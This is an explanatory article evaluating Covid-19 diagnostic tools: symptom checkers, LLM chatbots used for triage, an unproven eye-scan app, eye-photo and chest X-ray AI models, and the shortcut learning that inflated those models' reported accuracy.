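The US checker, run by the CDC, sent 38% of the cases on to some form of care and the UK checker 44%, compared with 77% for Japan's and 88% for Singapore's. More seriously, the US and UK checkers repeatedly advised patients to stay at home in cases that suggested severe Covid-19 or bacterial pneumonia. The UK checker told a 72-year-old with seven days of fever and cough to stay at home without any contact with a doctor or nurse. It classed users as less ill if they could still do some of their usual activities. None of the four checkers sent a feverish chemotherapy patient straight to an emergency department, although such patients may need antibiotics within half an hour.

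These percentages measure how many cases each checker referred, not how accurate it was, so a checker that sent everyone to a doctor would have scored 100%. The researchers chose the countries partly by the share of confirmed Covid-19 patients who had died, which was low in Singapore and high in the United Kingdom. That share depends heavily on how many mild cases a country finds by testing, so the study cannot show that better checkers saved lives. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because few clinicians would leave a 72-year-old with a week of fever at home without at least measuring oxygen levels.

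The CDC's tool flagged most patients with other diseases as possible Covid-19 cases in the comparison by Munsch and colleagues, but told most patients to stay at home in the four-country study. Although the first result suggests too much caution and the second too little, they are compatible, because a tool can flag nearly everyone with a cough as a possible case and still advise most of them to recover at home.

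### Missed emergencies and unnecessary visits

A government could avoid most missed emergencies by setting its checker to refer nearly everyone, but unnecessary referrals can also cause harm. The British checker handled more than 500,000 Covid-19 assessments a month, so raising the referral rate by ten percentage points would have led about 50,000 more people to contact a doctor or hospital every month. In a pandemic, some of them would catch the virus in the waiting room. Wallace and colleagues point out that unnecessary visits also make patients who need emergency care wait longer.

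Singapore's rules were meant to limit referrals by keeping young, healthy people at home early in their illness. If most users are over 65 or have an existing condition, the checker will still refer most of them.

*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a pre-pandemic review, found that most studies rated symptom checkers as less accurate or more cautious than health professionals. One system told users to see a doctor in 85% of cases, including some in which they could have looked after themselves.

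In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues tested whether triage had improved since a 2015 study by entering the same 45 general medical cases into 22 checkers available in 2020. The median share of correct advice was 56%, compared with 59% in 2015. Among apps that could recommend self-care, those in 2015 made 2.8 overly cautious errors for every risky one, but by 2020 the two were almost equally common. The 2015 apps missed about 21% of emergencies, while the 2020 apps missed more than 40%. Some apps did better than ordinary people at recognizing emergencies or at recognizing when self-care was enough, but none did better at both.

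Symptom checkers were less accurate at diagnosis than at triage. Wallace and colleagues reviewed ten studies in which checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases, while triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. These figures depend heavily on the choice of cases. WebMD's checker listed the correct diagnosis first in 53% of cases in one study and in 3% of hepatitis C patients in another. The 90% triage figure is the average for eight checkers in a study led by a team from Ada Health, which makes one of them.

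Riboli-Sasco and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and judged triage accuracy unsatisfactory in 9 of the 13 that measured it. In one study, the eight checkers described as using AI listed the correct diagnosis first in 46% of cases, compared with 32% for the rest. However, the AI label came from the checkers' own information for users and can cover anything from machine learning to simple rules.

### The Covid Symptom Study model

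The Covid Symptom Study instead used reports from real people, collected through an app that Zoe Global built with King's College London and Massachusetts General Hospital and launched in March 2020. Users recorded their health every day, along with any PCR test results. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020) used these reports to build a formula that predicts infection.

They started with 15,638 British users who had a test result, of whom 6,452 were positive. A random 80% of them served to fit the model and the remaining 20% to test it. The method was stepwise logistic regression, which adds and removes symptoms until further changes no longer improve the balance between a good fit and a simple formula. Of the eleven symptoms, four remained, along with age and sex:

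x = −1.32 − 0.01 × age + 0.44 × sex + 1.75 × loss of smell or taste + 0.31 × persistent cough + 0.49 × severe fatigue + 0.39 × skipped meals

Sex is 1 for men and 0 for women, and each symptom is 1 if the user reports it and 0 if not. The probability of infection is eˣ / (1 + eˣ), and the model predicts Covid-19 when this exceeds 50%, which happens when x is above zero. For a 40-year-old woman whose only symptom is loss of smell, x is 0.03 and the probability is 51%, so the result is positive. If she can smell normally but has the other three symptoms, the probability is 37%.

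In the British test group, the model had a sensitivity of 65%, a specificity of 78% and an AUC of 0.76. Menni and colleagues then tried it on 2,763 American users with a test result and found a sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 83% and the same AUC. The similar results in a second country give the model some support, although both groups used the same app.

At this cut-off, asking only about loss of smell or taste would have worked about as well as the full model, which also used other symptoms, age and sex. In the full British sample, 65% of those who tested positive and 23% of those who tested negative reported this loss, so a rule based on it alone would have had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 77%. In the American sample, the figures would have been 67% and 83%. Reported symptoms are therefore a useful baseline for more elaborate tools, and the UK government's study of cough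 and voice classifiers compared its audio models with them.

The publicity made the model sound more impressive than the paper did. Medical Xpress' *New AI diagnostic can predict COVID-19 without testing* (2020) republished the press release from King's College London. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at possibility of using real-time tracking*, the statistician Kevin McConway objected that the release mentioned AI and "nearly 80% accuracy", while the paper mentioned neither. The model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method from the mid-twentieth century. Its sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 73% in the British data and 79% in the American data. In the American group, a program that called everyone uninfected would have been 74% accurate.

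McConway considered the positive predictive value more useful. It was 69% in the British test group and 58% in the American one. The American figure is lower despite the better specificity because only 26% of the American users had tested positive, compared with 41% of the British. The predictive value would be even lower in a general population with far fewer infections.

Menni and colleagues applied the formula to 805,753 users who had reported symptoms but had no test result. It classed 140,312 of them, or 17.4%, as likely to have Covid-19. This figure is hard to interpret because, among users with a test result, the model had wrongly flagged 22% of the uninfected British ones. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 22% of the untested users even if none had been infected. At the American error rate, false positives alone could account for nearly all of the 17.4%. The model's error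 rates must therefore have differed between tested and untested users, and nobody had measured the difference.

There are good reasons to expect a difference. In spring 2020, people were more likely to get a test if they were seriously ill, worked in health care or had been in contact with a confirmed case. Menni and colleagues acknowledged that their total might be too high as a result. They also found signs that news coverage influenced answers. In Britain, the odds ratio between loss of smell and a positive test rose from 5.0 in late March and early April to 10.4 in mid-April, after widespread reports about the symptom. They saw no such trend in the United States. Johns Hopkins' *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19*, an appraisal of the study, adds that people who already knew they were positive may have been more likely to report a symptom they had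 read about. Menni's study did not report whether the symptom came before or after the test.

In the press release, Tim Spector of King's College London urged governments to tell people that a sudden loss of smell or taste was a reason to isolate. McConway thought this more valuable than the formula. The model did slightly worse in a later group. *Wearable sensor data and self-reported symptoms for COVID-19 detection* reports an AUC of 0.71 for symptoms alone among 333 people with symptoms, 54 of whom had tested positive. Adding data from wearable devices raised the AUC to 0.80.

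### Written cases and real patients

With written cases, researchers can give exactly the same patient to twenty checkers, include rare emergencies and repeat the test years later, without putting anyone at risk. They can also make the cases deliberately difficult. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based Swedish checker using reports of patients whom telephone services had wrongly triaged. If a checker advises staying at home in a written case of sepsis, that is good evidence of a dangerous flaw.

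Good results on written cases are much weaker evidence than good results on real patients. The writer of a case has already chosen the details that matter and described them clearly, which is often the hardest part for a sick person. Published cases also tend to describe severe or unusual illness. When a checker asks about something the case does not cover, the researchers have to invent an answer. Munsch and colleagues answered "I don't know" where they could and otherwise "No", which may have hidden symptoms the patient had. A set of cases has an artificial mix of diseases, so results on it cannot show how often a positive result will be correct among ordinary users.

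Fraser and colleagues tested Ada on patients at a hospital emergency department in Rhode Island in autumn 2019, shortly before the pandemic. Forty patients entered their symptoms on a tablet before seeing a doctor. In the 30 cases that the researchers could analyze for diagnosis, Ada's first suggestion matched one of the hospital's final diagnoses 30% of the time, and one of its top five did so 70% of the time. Three emergency doctors who saw only what the patients had typed matched the hospital's diagnosis with their first suggestion 47% of the time on average. The doctors' modest score suggests that much of the difficulty came from working with only the typed information, without an examination or laboratory tests.

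The same doctors also reviewed Ada's triage advice for 37 patients. In five cases (14%), at least two of the three considered it unsafe. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure runs from 54% to 86%. The study also excluded critically ill patients. Participants never saw Ada's results, so the study could not show whether they would have understood or followed the advice.

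### Chatbots with and without their users

Many people now describe their symptoms to a general chatbot instead of a symptom checker. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested both the chatbots alone and people using them.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an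 internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

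The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The chatbots made mistakes too. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

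The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones, so many left a relevant condition out of their answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it.

Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. The chatbots sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

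The participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three chatbots. A newer model may address both losses by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation, but a higher exam score does not show that it does. A traditional symptom checker avoids part of the first loss by asking about each symptom directly. The second loss can affect any tool that leaves the user to choose from a list of possible conditions. In the study by Munsch and colleagues, trained physicians prepared the symptoms and the researchers interpreted the results, so its scores correspond to those of the chatbots tested without participants.

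## An app that claimed to detect Covid-19 from a photo of the eye

In April 2021 Semic RF, an electronics company near Munich, announced SEMIC EyeScan, an app it said could detect Covid-19 from a smartphone photo of the eye. Doerries and Dabrowski (2021), in *Rollout of eye-scan test for coronavirus targeted by German firm*, reported for Reuters that the company claimed a "hit rate" of 95% for a three-minute scan. The app looked for the inflammation known as pink eye. Wolfgang Gruber, the managing director, said the company had isolated Covid-19 from "over two million different shades of pink" and had already tested the app on more than 70,000 people.

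Gruber hoped the app would allow crowds back into concerts and football matches. Companies would pay 480 euros a month, and private users would get access later. Semic RF had developed the app with colleagues in the United States and planned to launch it there by the end of May, if regulators agreed.

The company made stronger claims in other announcements. *Corona-Schnelltest per App*, an article on PTA IN LOVE, a German site for pharmacy staff, quotes a press release that gives a hit rate of 97%, which the company used for both sensitivity and specificity. According to Equities News' *German AI Company SEMIC RF Develops Eye Scan Test for COVID-19*, the company called its results "more reliable" than those of previous methods and said the app could also detect past infections and read blood pressure and temperature.

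Even with a test that had 97% sensitivity and specificity, a stadium would turn away about three healthy people for every infected one if 1% of spectators were infected.

### The missing study

PTA IN LOVE pointed out that Semic RF had presented no study data to support these figures. A writer for DocCheck, a German website for health professionals, searched the scientific literature for a paper on the app and found none. The company did not answer the writer's questions. Horst Helbig of the German Ophthalmological Society told the news service RND that there was no sign of a colour specific to Covid-19, and no scientific evidence that an eye examination could detect the virus.

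According to the design site ndion, the company acknowledged that EyeScan was not a rapid test under German infection-control rules and did not yet have the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the EU. Ndion also reported an application for EU authorization. According to DocCheck, the company also said that it had no special approval from the BfArM, the German regulator for medicines and medical devices. In *Real or sci-fi?*, Buda (2021) asked the European Commission about the app. There appears to be no public record of a later approval, launch or published study.

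The most impressive part of the claim, the 70,000 people, means little without knowing how many were infected, how the company established this, and whether it had used the same people to develop the app. Older company notices raise further doubts. *Re:本家のサイト* (Anonymous Coward, 2021), a post on the Japanese technology site srad, reproduces two of them from the company's website. The first, from 22 April 2020, gives a hit rate of over 70% for Covid-19, and the second, from 18 May, gives over 95%. Both attribute the result to the same evaluation of 70,000 patient records. If the company had adjusted its software until it did better on those records, the higher figure would not show how well the app worked on anyone else.

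The second notice also gives the same hit rate for bile disorders, diabetes, floaters, hepatitis, influenza, leaky gut, liver disease, lung disease, stomach tumours, spondylitis (inflammation of the spine), typhus and uterine fibroids. It adds that the app can detect alcohol, drugs and nicotine. TECH360.TV's *Eye Scan Test App To Detect COVID-19 Soon To Be Launched* (2021) reproduces the same list. Some of these conditions affect the eye, as when liver disease turns the white of the eye yellow, but there is no established eye colour for uterine fibroids, and the company would have needed separate evidence for each condition. A single hit rate for all of them makes it hard to tell what the company had measured. The srad user wondered whether it was the share of sick people whose disease the app had named correctly, which would exclude false positives among healthy people.

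### How often Covid-19 causes red eyes

An app that detects Covid-19 by looking for red eyes will miss infected people whose eyes are not red. In *Ocular manifestations and clinical characteristics of 535 cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2020), 27 patients, or 5.0%, had red eyes during their illness. The DocCheck writer used this study to make the same point but misquoted it, saying that 333 of the 535 patients had chronic conjunctivitis (long-lasting inflammation of the eye's outer membrane). The paper gives 33, or 6.2%, and lists the condition among the patients' chronic eye diseases, so it is not evidence of an effect of the virus.

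The effect on sensitivity follows from a simple formula:

sensitivity = r × d + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the share of infected people with red eyes, d is the share of that group whom the app detects, and f is the share of infected people with clear eyes who get a positive result. If the app relies on redness, it can't distinguish infected people with clear eyes from healthy people, so f is about the same as the false alarm rate, which is 3% at the claimed specificity of 97%. If r is 5%, then even an app that detected every infected person with red eyes would have a sensitivity of 5% + 95% × 3%, or about 8%. Out of 1,000 infected people, it would detect 50 because of their eyes and about 29 by chance, and miss the rest. To reach a sensitivity of 97%, it would have to give a positive result to about 97% of people with clear eyes, including healthy people.

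A shade of pink unique to Covid-19 would help the app avoid false positives in people with hay fever or another eye infection, but the app would still miss infected people whose eyes never turned pink. There is also little reason to expect such a shade, since the review *Eye* notes that pink eye due to Covid-19 may look like any viral conjunctivitis.

The 5% figure is uncertain. Chen and colleagues relied mostly on patients' own reports, given by smartphone questionnaire and telephone, and had no uninfected comparison group. *Ocular Manifestations of Patients with Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a review, rates the study at high risk of bias. It also lists a report by WHO and China that found red eyes in 0.8% of 55,924 patients, and a study of 93 patients, rated at low risk of bias, that found them in 21.5%. Pooled estimates fall between these two rates. *Ocular Lesions Related to COVID‐19 and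 Its Vaccines* cites 7.6% from 30 studies, and *Ocular surface manifestations of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* gives 10.9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 19%).

| Source of the estimate | Infected people with red eyes | Highest sensitivity at 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| WHO and China | 0.8% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.0% | 8% |
| 30 pooled studies | 7.6% | 10% |
| Pooled estimate with the wide interval | 10.9% | 14% |
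| Study of 93 patients | 21.5% | 24% |

Some studies report higher figures, but these usually cover more than redness. *Characteristics of Ocular Findings of Patients With Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reported eye signs, including watering and swelling, in 12 of 38 hospital patients. According to Chen and colleagues, only three of the 38 had red eyes. Wu and colleagues also found that eye signs were more common in severe illness. Chen and colleagues excluded severe cases, so their patients are more like the people who would scan themselves at the entrance to an office or a stadium.

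The percentages in the table are probably too high for a single scan, because they count people who had red eyes at any time during their illness. In Wuhan the redness lasted 5.9 days on average. If an infection lasted two weeks and the scan took place on a random day, about 2% of infected people would have red eyes that day. Red eyes were the first symptom in four of the 535 patients, so the app would rarely have caught an infection before other symptoms appeared.

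### A colour too faint to see

Semic RF could reply that its app measures a change too faint for a doctor or patient to notice. According to ndion, the AI was supposed to detect "tiny and characteristic color changes", and the app took 80 to 100 images each time the user pressed the button. A camera records colour as numbers, and averaging many images can reveal a difference that people cannot see. If nearly every infected person had such a change, the app's sensitivity could exceed the share of infected people with visibly red eyes.

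This is possible in principle, but the company's technical details do not make it likely. In its notices, the company credits much of the progress to the YUV colour model, which stores each pixel as one brightness value and two colour values instead of amounts of red, green and blue. Converting to YUV only rearranges what the camera has already recorded, so it adds no information about the eye. A very faint change in colour would also be easy to confuse with the effect of a different phone, lamp or skin tone.

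Choosing from two million shades is another weakness. TECH360.TV reports that the company had used findings from 450 infected people to identify the right shade. If none of the shades had anything to do with Covid-19, but each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to separate those people from a healthy group, about 2,000 shades would appear to work on average. The company would have needed to choose one shade and then test it on new people.

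A small study could test the claim. Researchers could photograph people at a clinic before their PCR tests, using the same phone and lighting, and eye doctors blinded to the results could sort the photos into red and clear eyes. The important result would be the app's sensitivity among infected people with clear eyes. With 30 such people, an app as good as claimed should detect about 29, while one that relied on visible redness should detect about one. The study would also need people with colds and hay fever, to check that the app was not just detecting irritation. Photographing the infected participants again after they recovered would show whether the colour disappeared with the infection.

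### Published studies of eye photos

A separate project by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and a company called Aimomics did publish results for a neural network that classified photos of the eye region. None of the project's three studies tested EyeScan, but they are the closest thing to evidence for the idea behind it.

In the first study, *A New Screening Method for COVID-19 based on Ocular Feature Recognition* (2020), Fu, Li and colleagues photographed the eyes of 104 people with Covid-19, 131 with other lung diseases, 68 with eye diseases and 136 healthy volunteers. They reported an AUC above 0.95 for each group on held-back data, and argued that machine learning can recognize subtle signs that eye doctors miss. Including patients with other diseases made the test fairly demanding. However, doctors photographed the Covid-19 patients at the bedside with two smartphones, while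 no standard device was used for the healthy volunteers. The network could therefore have used differences between cameras or rooms to tell the groups apart. The researchers knew of this risk, because they specified the same phone model for every group in their instructions for future data collection.

In the second study, *Rapid COVID-19 Risk Screening by Eye-region Manifestations* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the researchers could see eye signs with the naked eye in 17 of the 46 infected people in the test group, or about 37%. The network's sensitivity was 100% in two rounds of testing and 87.5% in a third, so it detected many infected people whose eyes looked normal. Specificity was between 83% and 88%. The abstract gives both sensitivity and specificity as more than 94%, but only the AUC reached 0.94 in all three rounds.

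Either the network had detected an invisible sign of Covid-19 or it was using something else in the photos. All the infected people were in a hospital in Shijiazhuang, while the 117 healthy controls were in Wuhan, and the staff in each city used different phones. Location cannot fully explain the results. Another 44 controls had recovered from Covid-19 and were photographed at the Shijiazhuang hospital. The network produced only 24 false positives among the 166 controls, so it must have correctly classified at least 20 of these recovered patients. But staff photographed the recovered patients with four phones and the infected ones with two, so the network may still have relied on differences between the cameras.

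The largest study, *The Report on China-Spain Joint Clinical Testing for Rapid COVID-19 Risk Screening* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2021), tested the network on 478 people in China and Spain, 64 of them infected. Aimomics funded the work. For single photos, the AUC was 0.913, with a sensitivity of 69.5% and a specificity of 90.4%, both below WHO's minimums for point-of-care tests. The network detected 50 of the 64 infected people (78%) when the researchers averaged the scores of each person's photos, and 61 (95%) when they used each person's highest score. Using the highest score also gives every healthy person several chances of a false positive. With four photos and independent errors, a specificity of 90.4% per photo would fall to 67% per person, though the real drop would probably be smaller because errors on photos of the same face are unlikely to be independent.

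The people used for training and testing came from the same hospitals, so this was not a full external validation. In the training and tuning data, the group from Hebei, the province around Shijiazhuang, had 20 infected people and no controls, so the network could have learned to associate that group's phones with infection. Spain contributed only eight infected people to the test. The confidence intervals are too narrow because the researchers calculated them as if every photo came from a different person. Wilson's method gives an interval of 67% to 86% for the 50 out of 64.

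Fu and colleagues cite another result as evidence that the network can detect infections without symptoms. Its sensitivity per photo was 72.8% among 23 infected people in Shanghai whom they describe as asymptomatic, compared with 71.2% among all the infected people there. Either a real but invisible eye sign or a shortcut could produce this result. The similarity of the two figures is a reason to suspect a shortcut, because visible eye signs are more common in severe illness and one would expect a faint sign to be harder to detect in people who feel well.

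## Chest X-ray photos read by AI over WhatsApp

XraySetu was a free Indian service that analyzed chest X-rays with AI and returned the result over WhatsApp. A doctor photographed the patient's X-ray, sent the picture to a chatbot and received a two-page report within minutes. The service was for doctors with access to an X-ray machine, not for patients. BioSpectrum India's *ARTPARK launches AI-driven chest X-ray interpretation for COVID-19* (2021) reported the launch on 27 May. XraySetu's makers were the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, the start-up Niramai and ARTPARK, a non-profit foundation that IISc had set up with government support.

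According to the Department of Science & Technology's *A new AI-driven platform will facilitate early-COVID interventions over Whatsapp*, the Indian government's announcement of the service, tests were taking more than a week in some cities, and rural areas were worse off. Radiologists were also scarce. ARTPARK's founder, Umakant Soni, spoke of one for more than a million people, although the developers later said one per 100,000. According to IISc's *AI-driven XraySetu for early-Covid interventions over WhatsApp*, X-ray machines were much easier to find than PCR tests, so the team hoped an X-ray could serve as a "proxy" for PCR.

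Each report gave a probability of Covid-19 and a heatmap marking the parts of the image that had most influenced the result, so that the doctor could check them. The software also looked for 14 other lung conditions, including tuberculosis. More than 300 rural doctors had tried it in a ten-month pilot, which had produced about 1,200 reports. Science India put the number of doctors at about 500 and reported that Soni wanted a network of 10,000 before a third wave.

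### The claimed accuracy

The announcement gives a sensitivity of 98.86% and a specificity of 74.74%. If 100 of 1,000 X-rayed patients were infected, then at the claimed rates the software would detect 99 of them but would also flag about 227 of the 900 uninfected patients. Only 99 of the 326 positive results, or 30%, would be right. In a clinic where half the patients had Covid-19, 80% of positive results would be right. More than 98% of negative results would be right in both cases, so on these figures a doctor could have used XraySetu to rule out Covid-19 but would have needed another test to confirm it.

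That use depends on the sensitivity, for which the announcement offers little support. The developers had "tested and validated" the software on more than 125,000 X-rays from the "National Institute of Health, UK" and more than 1,000 Indian Covid-19 patients. The first source is probably the public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), because IISc's page about the pilot version, *Diagnosing COVID-19 using Chest X-ray*, lists NIH images among the training data. The NIH collection cannot contain Covid-19 cases, because *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used its 112,120 images before the pandemic.

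The sensitivity figure must therefore be based on the Indian patients. The announcement does not say how ill they were, how the team confirmed their infections, or whether the team also used some of their images to train the software. Nor does it say which uninfected patients the specificity figure is based on. If they were NIH patients whose images the team had used for training, the true specificity could be even lower than 74.74%.

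### Why a normal X-ray does not rule out infection

An infected person can have a normal chest X-ray, especially in the first days of illness. The hazy patches that Covid-19 causes in the lungs may be too thin to show on an X-ray, and the heart or diaphragm can hide patches near the base of the lungs, according to the literature review *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia*. Visible changes tend to peak 10 to 12 days after symptoms begin. In a study of 64 infected patients that the review cites, 13 never had an abnormal X-ray during their illness. The first X-ray detected only 69% of infections in the same study, according to *Diagnostic Value of Imaging Modalities for COVID-19*. The pooled estimate in a 2021 Cochrane review was higher, at 80.6% (95% confidence interval 69.1% to 88.6%), as *Diagnostic accuracy of thoracic imaging modalities for the detection of COVID-19* (2022) reports.

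The formula for the eye app gives a rough check on XraySetu's claim. If 69% of infected patients have visible lung changes, and the software detects all of them but can't distinguish the other 31% from uninfected people, it will flag that 31% at the false alarm rate of about 25%. Its sensitivity would then be 69% + 31% × 25%, or about 77%. Using the Cochrane estimate instead of 69% gives about 85%. For the sensitivity to reach the claimed 98.86%, more than 98% of infected patients would need visible changes. That is plausible for people in hospital with severe pneumonia, but much less so for the early cases that XraySetu's makers hoped to find.

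Software might also detect changes that radiologists miss. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* offers some support for this. The study tested a hospital model on X-rays that included 38 from patients who had tested positive by PCR but whose original radiology reports were normal. The model classified 17 of the 38 as Covid-19, while none of the seven radiologists in the study identified more than two. Given its specificity of 96.6%, the model would be expected to flag only one or two by chance. But it missed more than half of these infections, and its overall sensitivity on the internal test set was 68.3%.

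### The missing validation study

The page about the pilot version promised a paper with further details "soon", but there appears to be no published study of XraySetu's accuracy. The closest is *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include the two scientists who started the project. It examined how WhatsApp's image compression affects standard Covid-19 models, but did not test XraySetu.

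The researchers sent 6,562 X-ray files through WhatsApp, which reduced their total size by 95%, and ran eight models on the originals and the compressed copies. Between 4.4% and 11.7% of the results changed, depending on the model. These figures count changes in either direction and do not show which result was right. They may also understate the problem, because the researchers sent image files directly, whereas a doctor who photographs a film adds glare, blur and a tilted angle.

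Antony and colleagues also used heatmaps to check which parts of the images the models relied on. On average, less than 40% of the highlighted area lay inside the lungs in 66% of the original images and 70% of the WhatsApp copies. They reduced both this problem and the share of changed results with multi-task learning, in which a network learns several related jobs at once, such as detecting Covid-19, recognizing other lung conditions and drawing a box around signs of pneumonia. The share of changed results fell from an average of 7% to 4.2% for the two networks they modified. XraySetu's pilot version also used multi-task learning, so it may have been more stable than the standard models, but stability does not show how many infections it missed.

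### The COVID AI app

AI Biokinetic Technologies' *COVID AI* (2020) was a free iPhone app for analyzing X-rays and other scans. The company wrote in the App Store that it updated the app "to provide more accurate diagnostics". The description on the same page calls the app a screening aid for radiologists and clinicians and states that it is "not intended to diagnose, treat, or cure the coronavirus". The description reports no sensitivity or specificity and cites no study.

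It was also unclear who the app was for. Its description presents it as a tool for clinicians but also offers users "insight on potential symptoms you may experience". Describing an app as a tool for clinicians can affect how regulators classify it, but gives a worried user little help in interpreting a positive result.

### How a model learns a shortcut

XraySetu's developers had very few X-rays from Covid-19 patients, so they used transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained to recognize features in other images. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used the same general method and described each step in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*. They took ResNet50, a network trained on ordinary colour photographs, left nearly all of it unchanged, and added a small final part that converts the features the network detects into p, the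 estimated probability of Covid-19.

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts this final part to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the estimates are from the labels:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a Covid-19 image and 0 for any other. If the patient has Covid-19, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The loss depends only on y and the estimate, so a model can also achieve a low loss by recognizing the scanner that took the Covid-19 images, which is often easier than recognizing the disease.

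Ben Ahmed and colleagues first trained their model on 434 images of Covid-19 and 430 of other pneumonia, drawn from six collections. On held-back images from the same collections, the model had an AUC of 0.997. They found this suspicious because expert radiologists have difficulty with the task, so they trained new models with one collection per group and tested them on collections not used in training.

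| Source of the training images | AUC, same collections | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 from Germany, other pneumonia from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Both groups from the Valencia region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing. The model had probably learned some feature of the German images that, in the new collections, was more common among patients without Covid-19. The researchers had cropped the images to the lung area, which removed the letters and arrows near the edges, but this did not prevent the problem. Taking images of patients with and without Covid-19 from the same region helped, but most of the model's apparent skill still disappeared on new data.

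### Which features the models used

In the X-ray study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that models used the side markers on films, the positive images also came from one collection and the negative images from another. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School. Techniques that correct for a weaker link between source and disease fail here because neither collection contains both infected and uninfected patients.

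The models lost half their performance on outside images, which would lower a nearly perfect AUC to about 0.75 if performance is measured as the AUC's margin above 0.5. The team then used two methods to find out which features the models relied on. Saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, mark the pixels that most affect a result. Generative networks can redraw an X-ray to make the model more or less likely to classify it as Covid-19, so researchers can see what changed. Besides the side markers, the important features included the corners of the image, the patient's position and the diaphragm. Some maps also highlighted the lungs.

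DeGrave and his colleagues also trained models on images from a single region, expecting less confounding, but performance fell by a similar amount on outside data. DeGrave thought few if any hospitals had used such models to treat patients, since most had PCR tests and were wary of liability. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* tested models trained on COVIDx, the public image collection associated with COVID-Net, and found that the accuracy of those models on outside and hospital images was never above 45%.

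### Why external testing can miss shortcuts

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a finding by DeGrave's team that good performance on external data is not enough to show that a model is reliable. A patient's position, like their sex, can be a shortcut that works at more than one hospital. Staff usually X-ray patients standing up, from back to front, but often X-ray them from front to back when they are too ill to get up. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) warns that a model may associate the front-to-back view with severe disease.

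Suppose two hospitals each use the front-to-back view for 80% of their Covid-19 patients and 30% of their other patients. A model that recognizes only the view will have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% at both hospitals. External validation will appear to confirm its accuracy, even though it has learned nothing about Covid-19. Researchers could expose the shortcut by comparing only patients whose X-rays show the same view, because the model would then give them all the same diagnosis.

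Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected that shortcuts had carried over in their own data. On Covid-19 images from Arkansas, which neither model had seen, the model trained on Spanish Covid-19 images was right 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the one trained on German images. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the model learned more about the disease from the Spanish images or whether those images shared some irrelevant feature with the American ones.

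### A review that found no model ready for clinical use

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on machine learning models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 passed an initial screening. The version published in 2021 reviewed 62 in detail and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use, as the University of Cambridge reported. The preprint, which covers 61 papers, gives these counts:

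| Problem | Papers out of 61 |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one area | 54 |
| Internal validation only | 47 |
| High risk of bias from the choice of participants | 45 |
| Comparison group from a collection of children aged one to five | 16 |

Comparing Covid-19 patients with children is a serious flaw that can produce an excellent score. Most Covid-19 patients in these studies were adults, so a model could separate the groups by ribcage size. Many papers that used the children's images did not mention the patients' ages.

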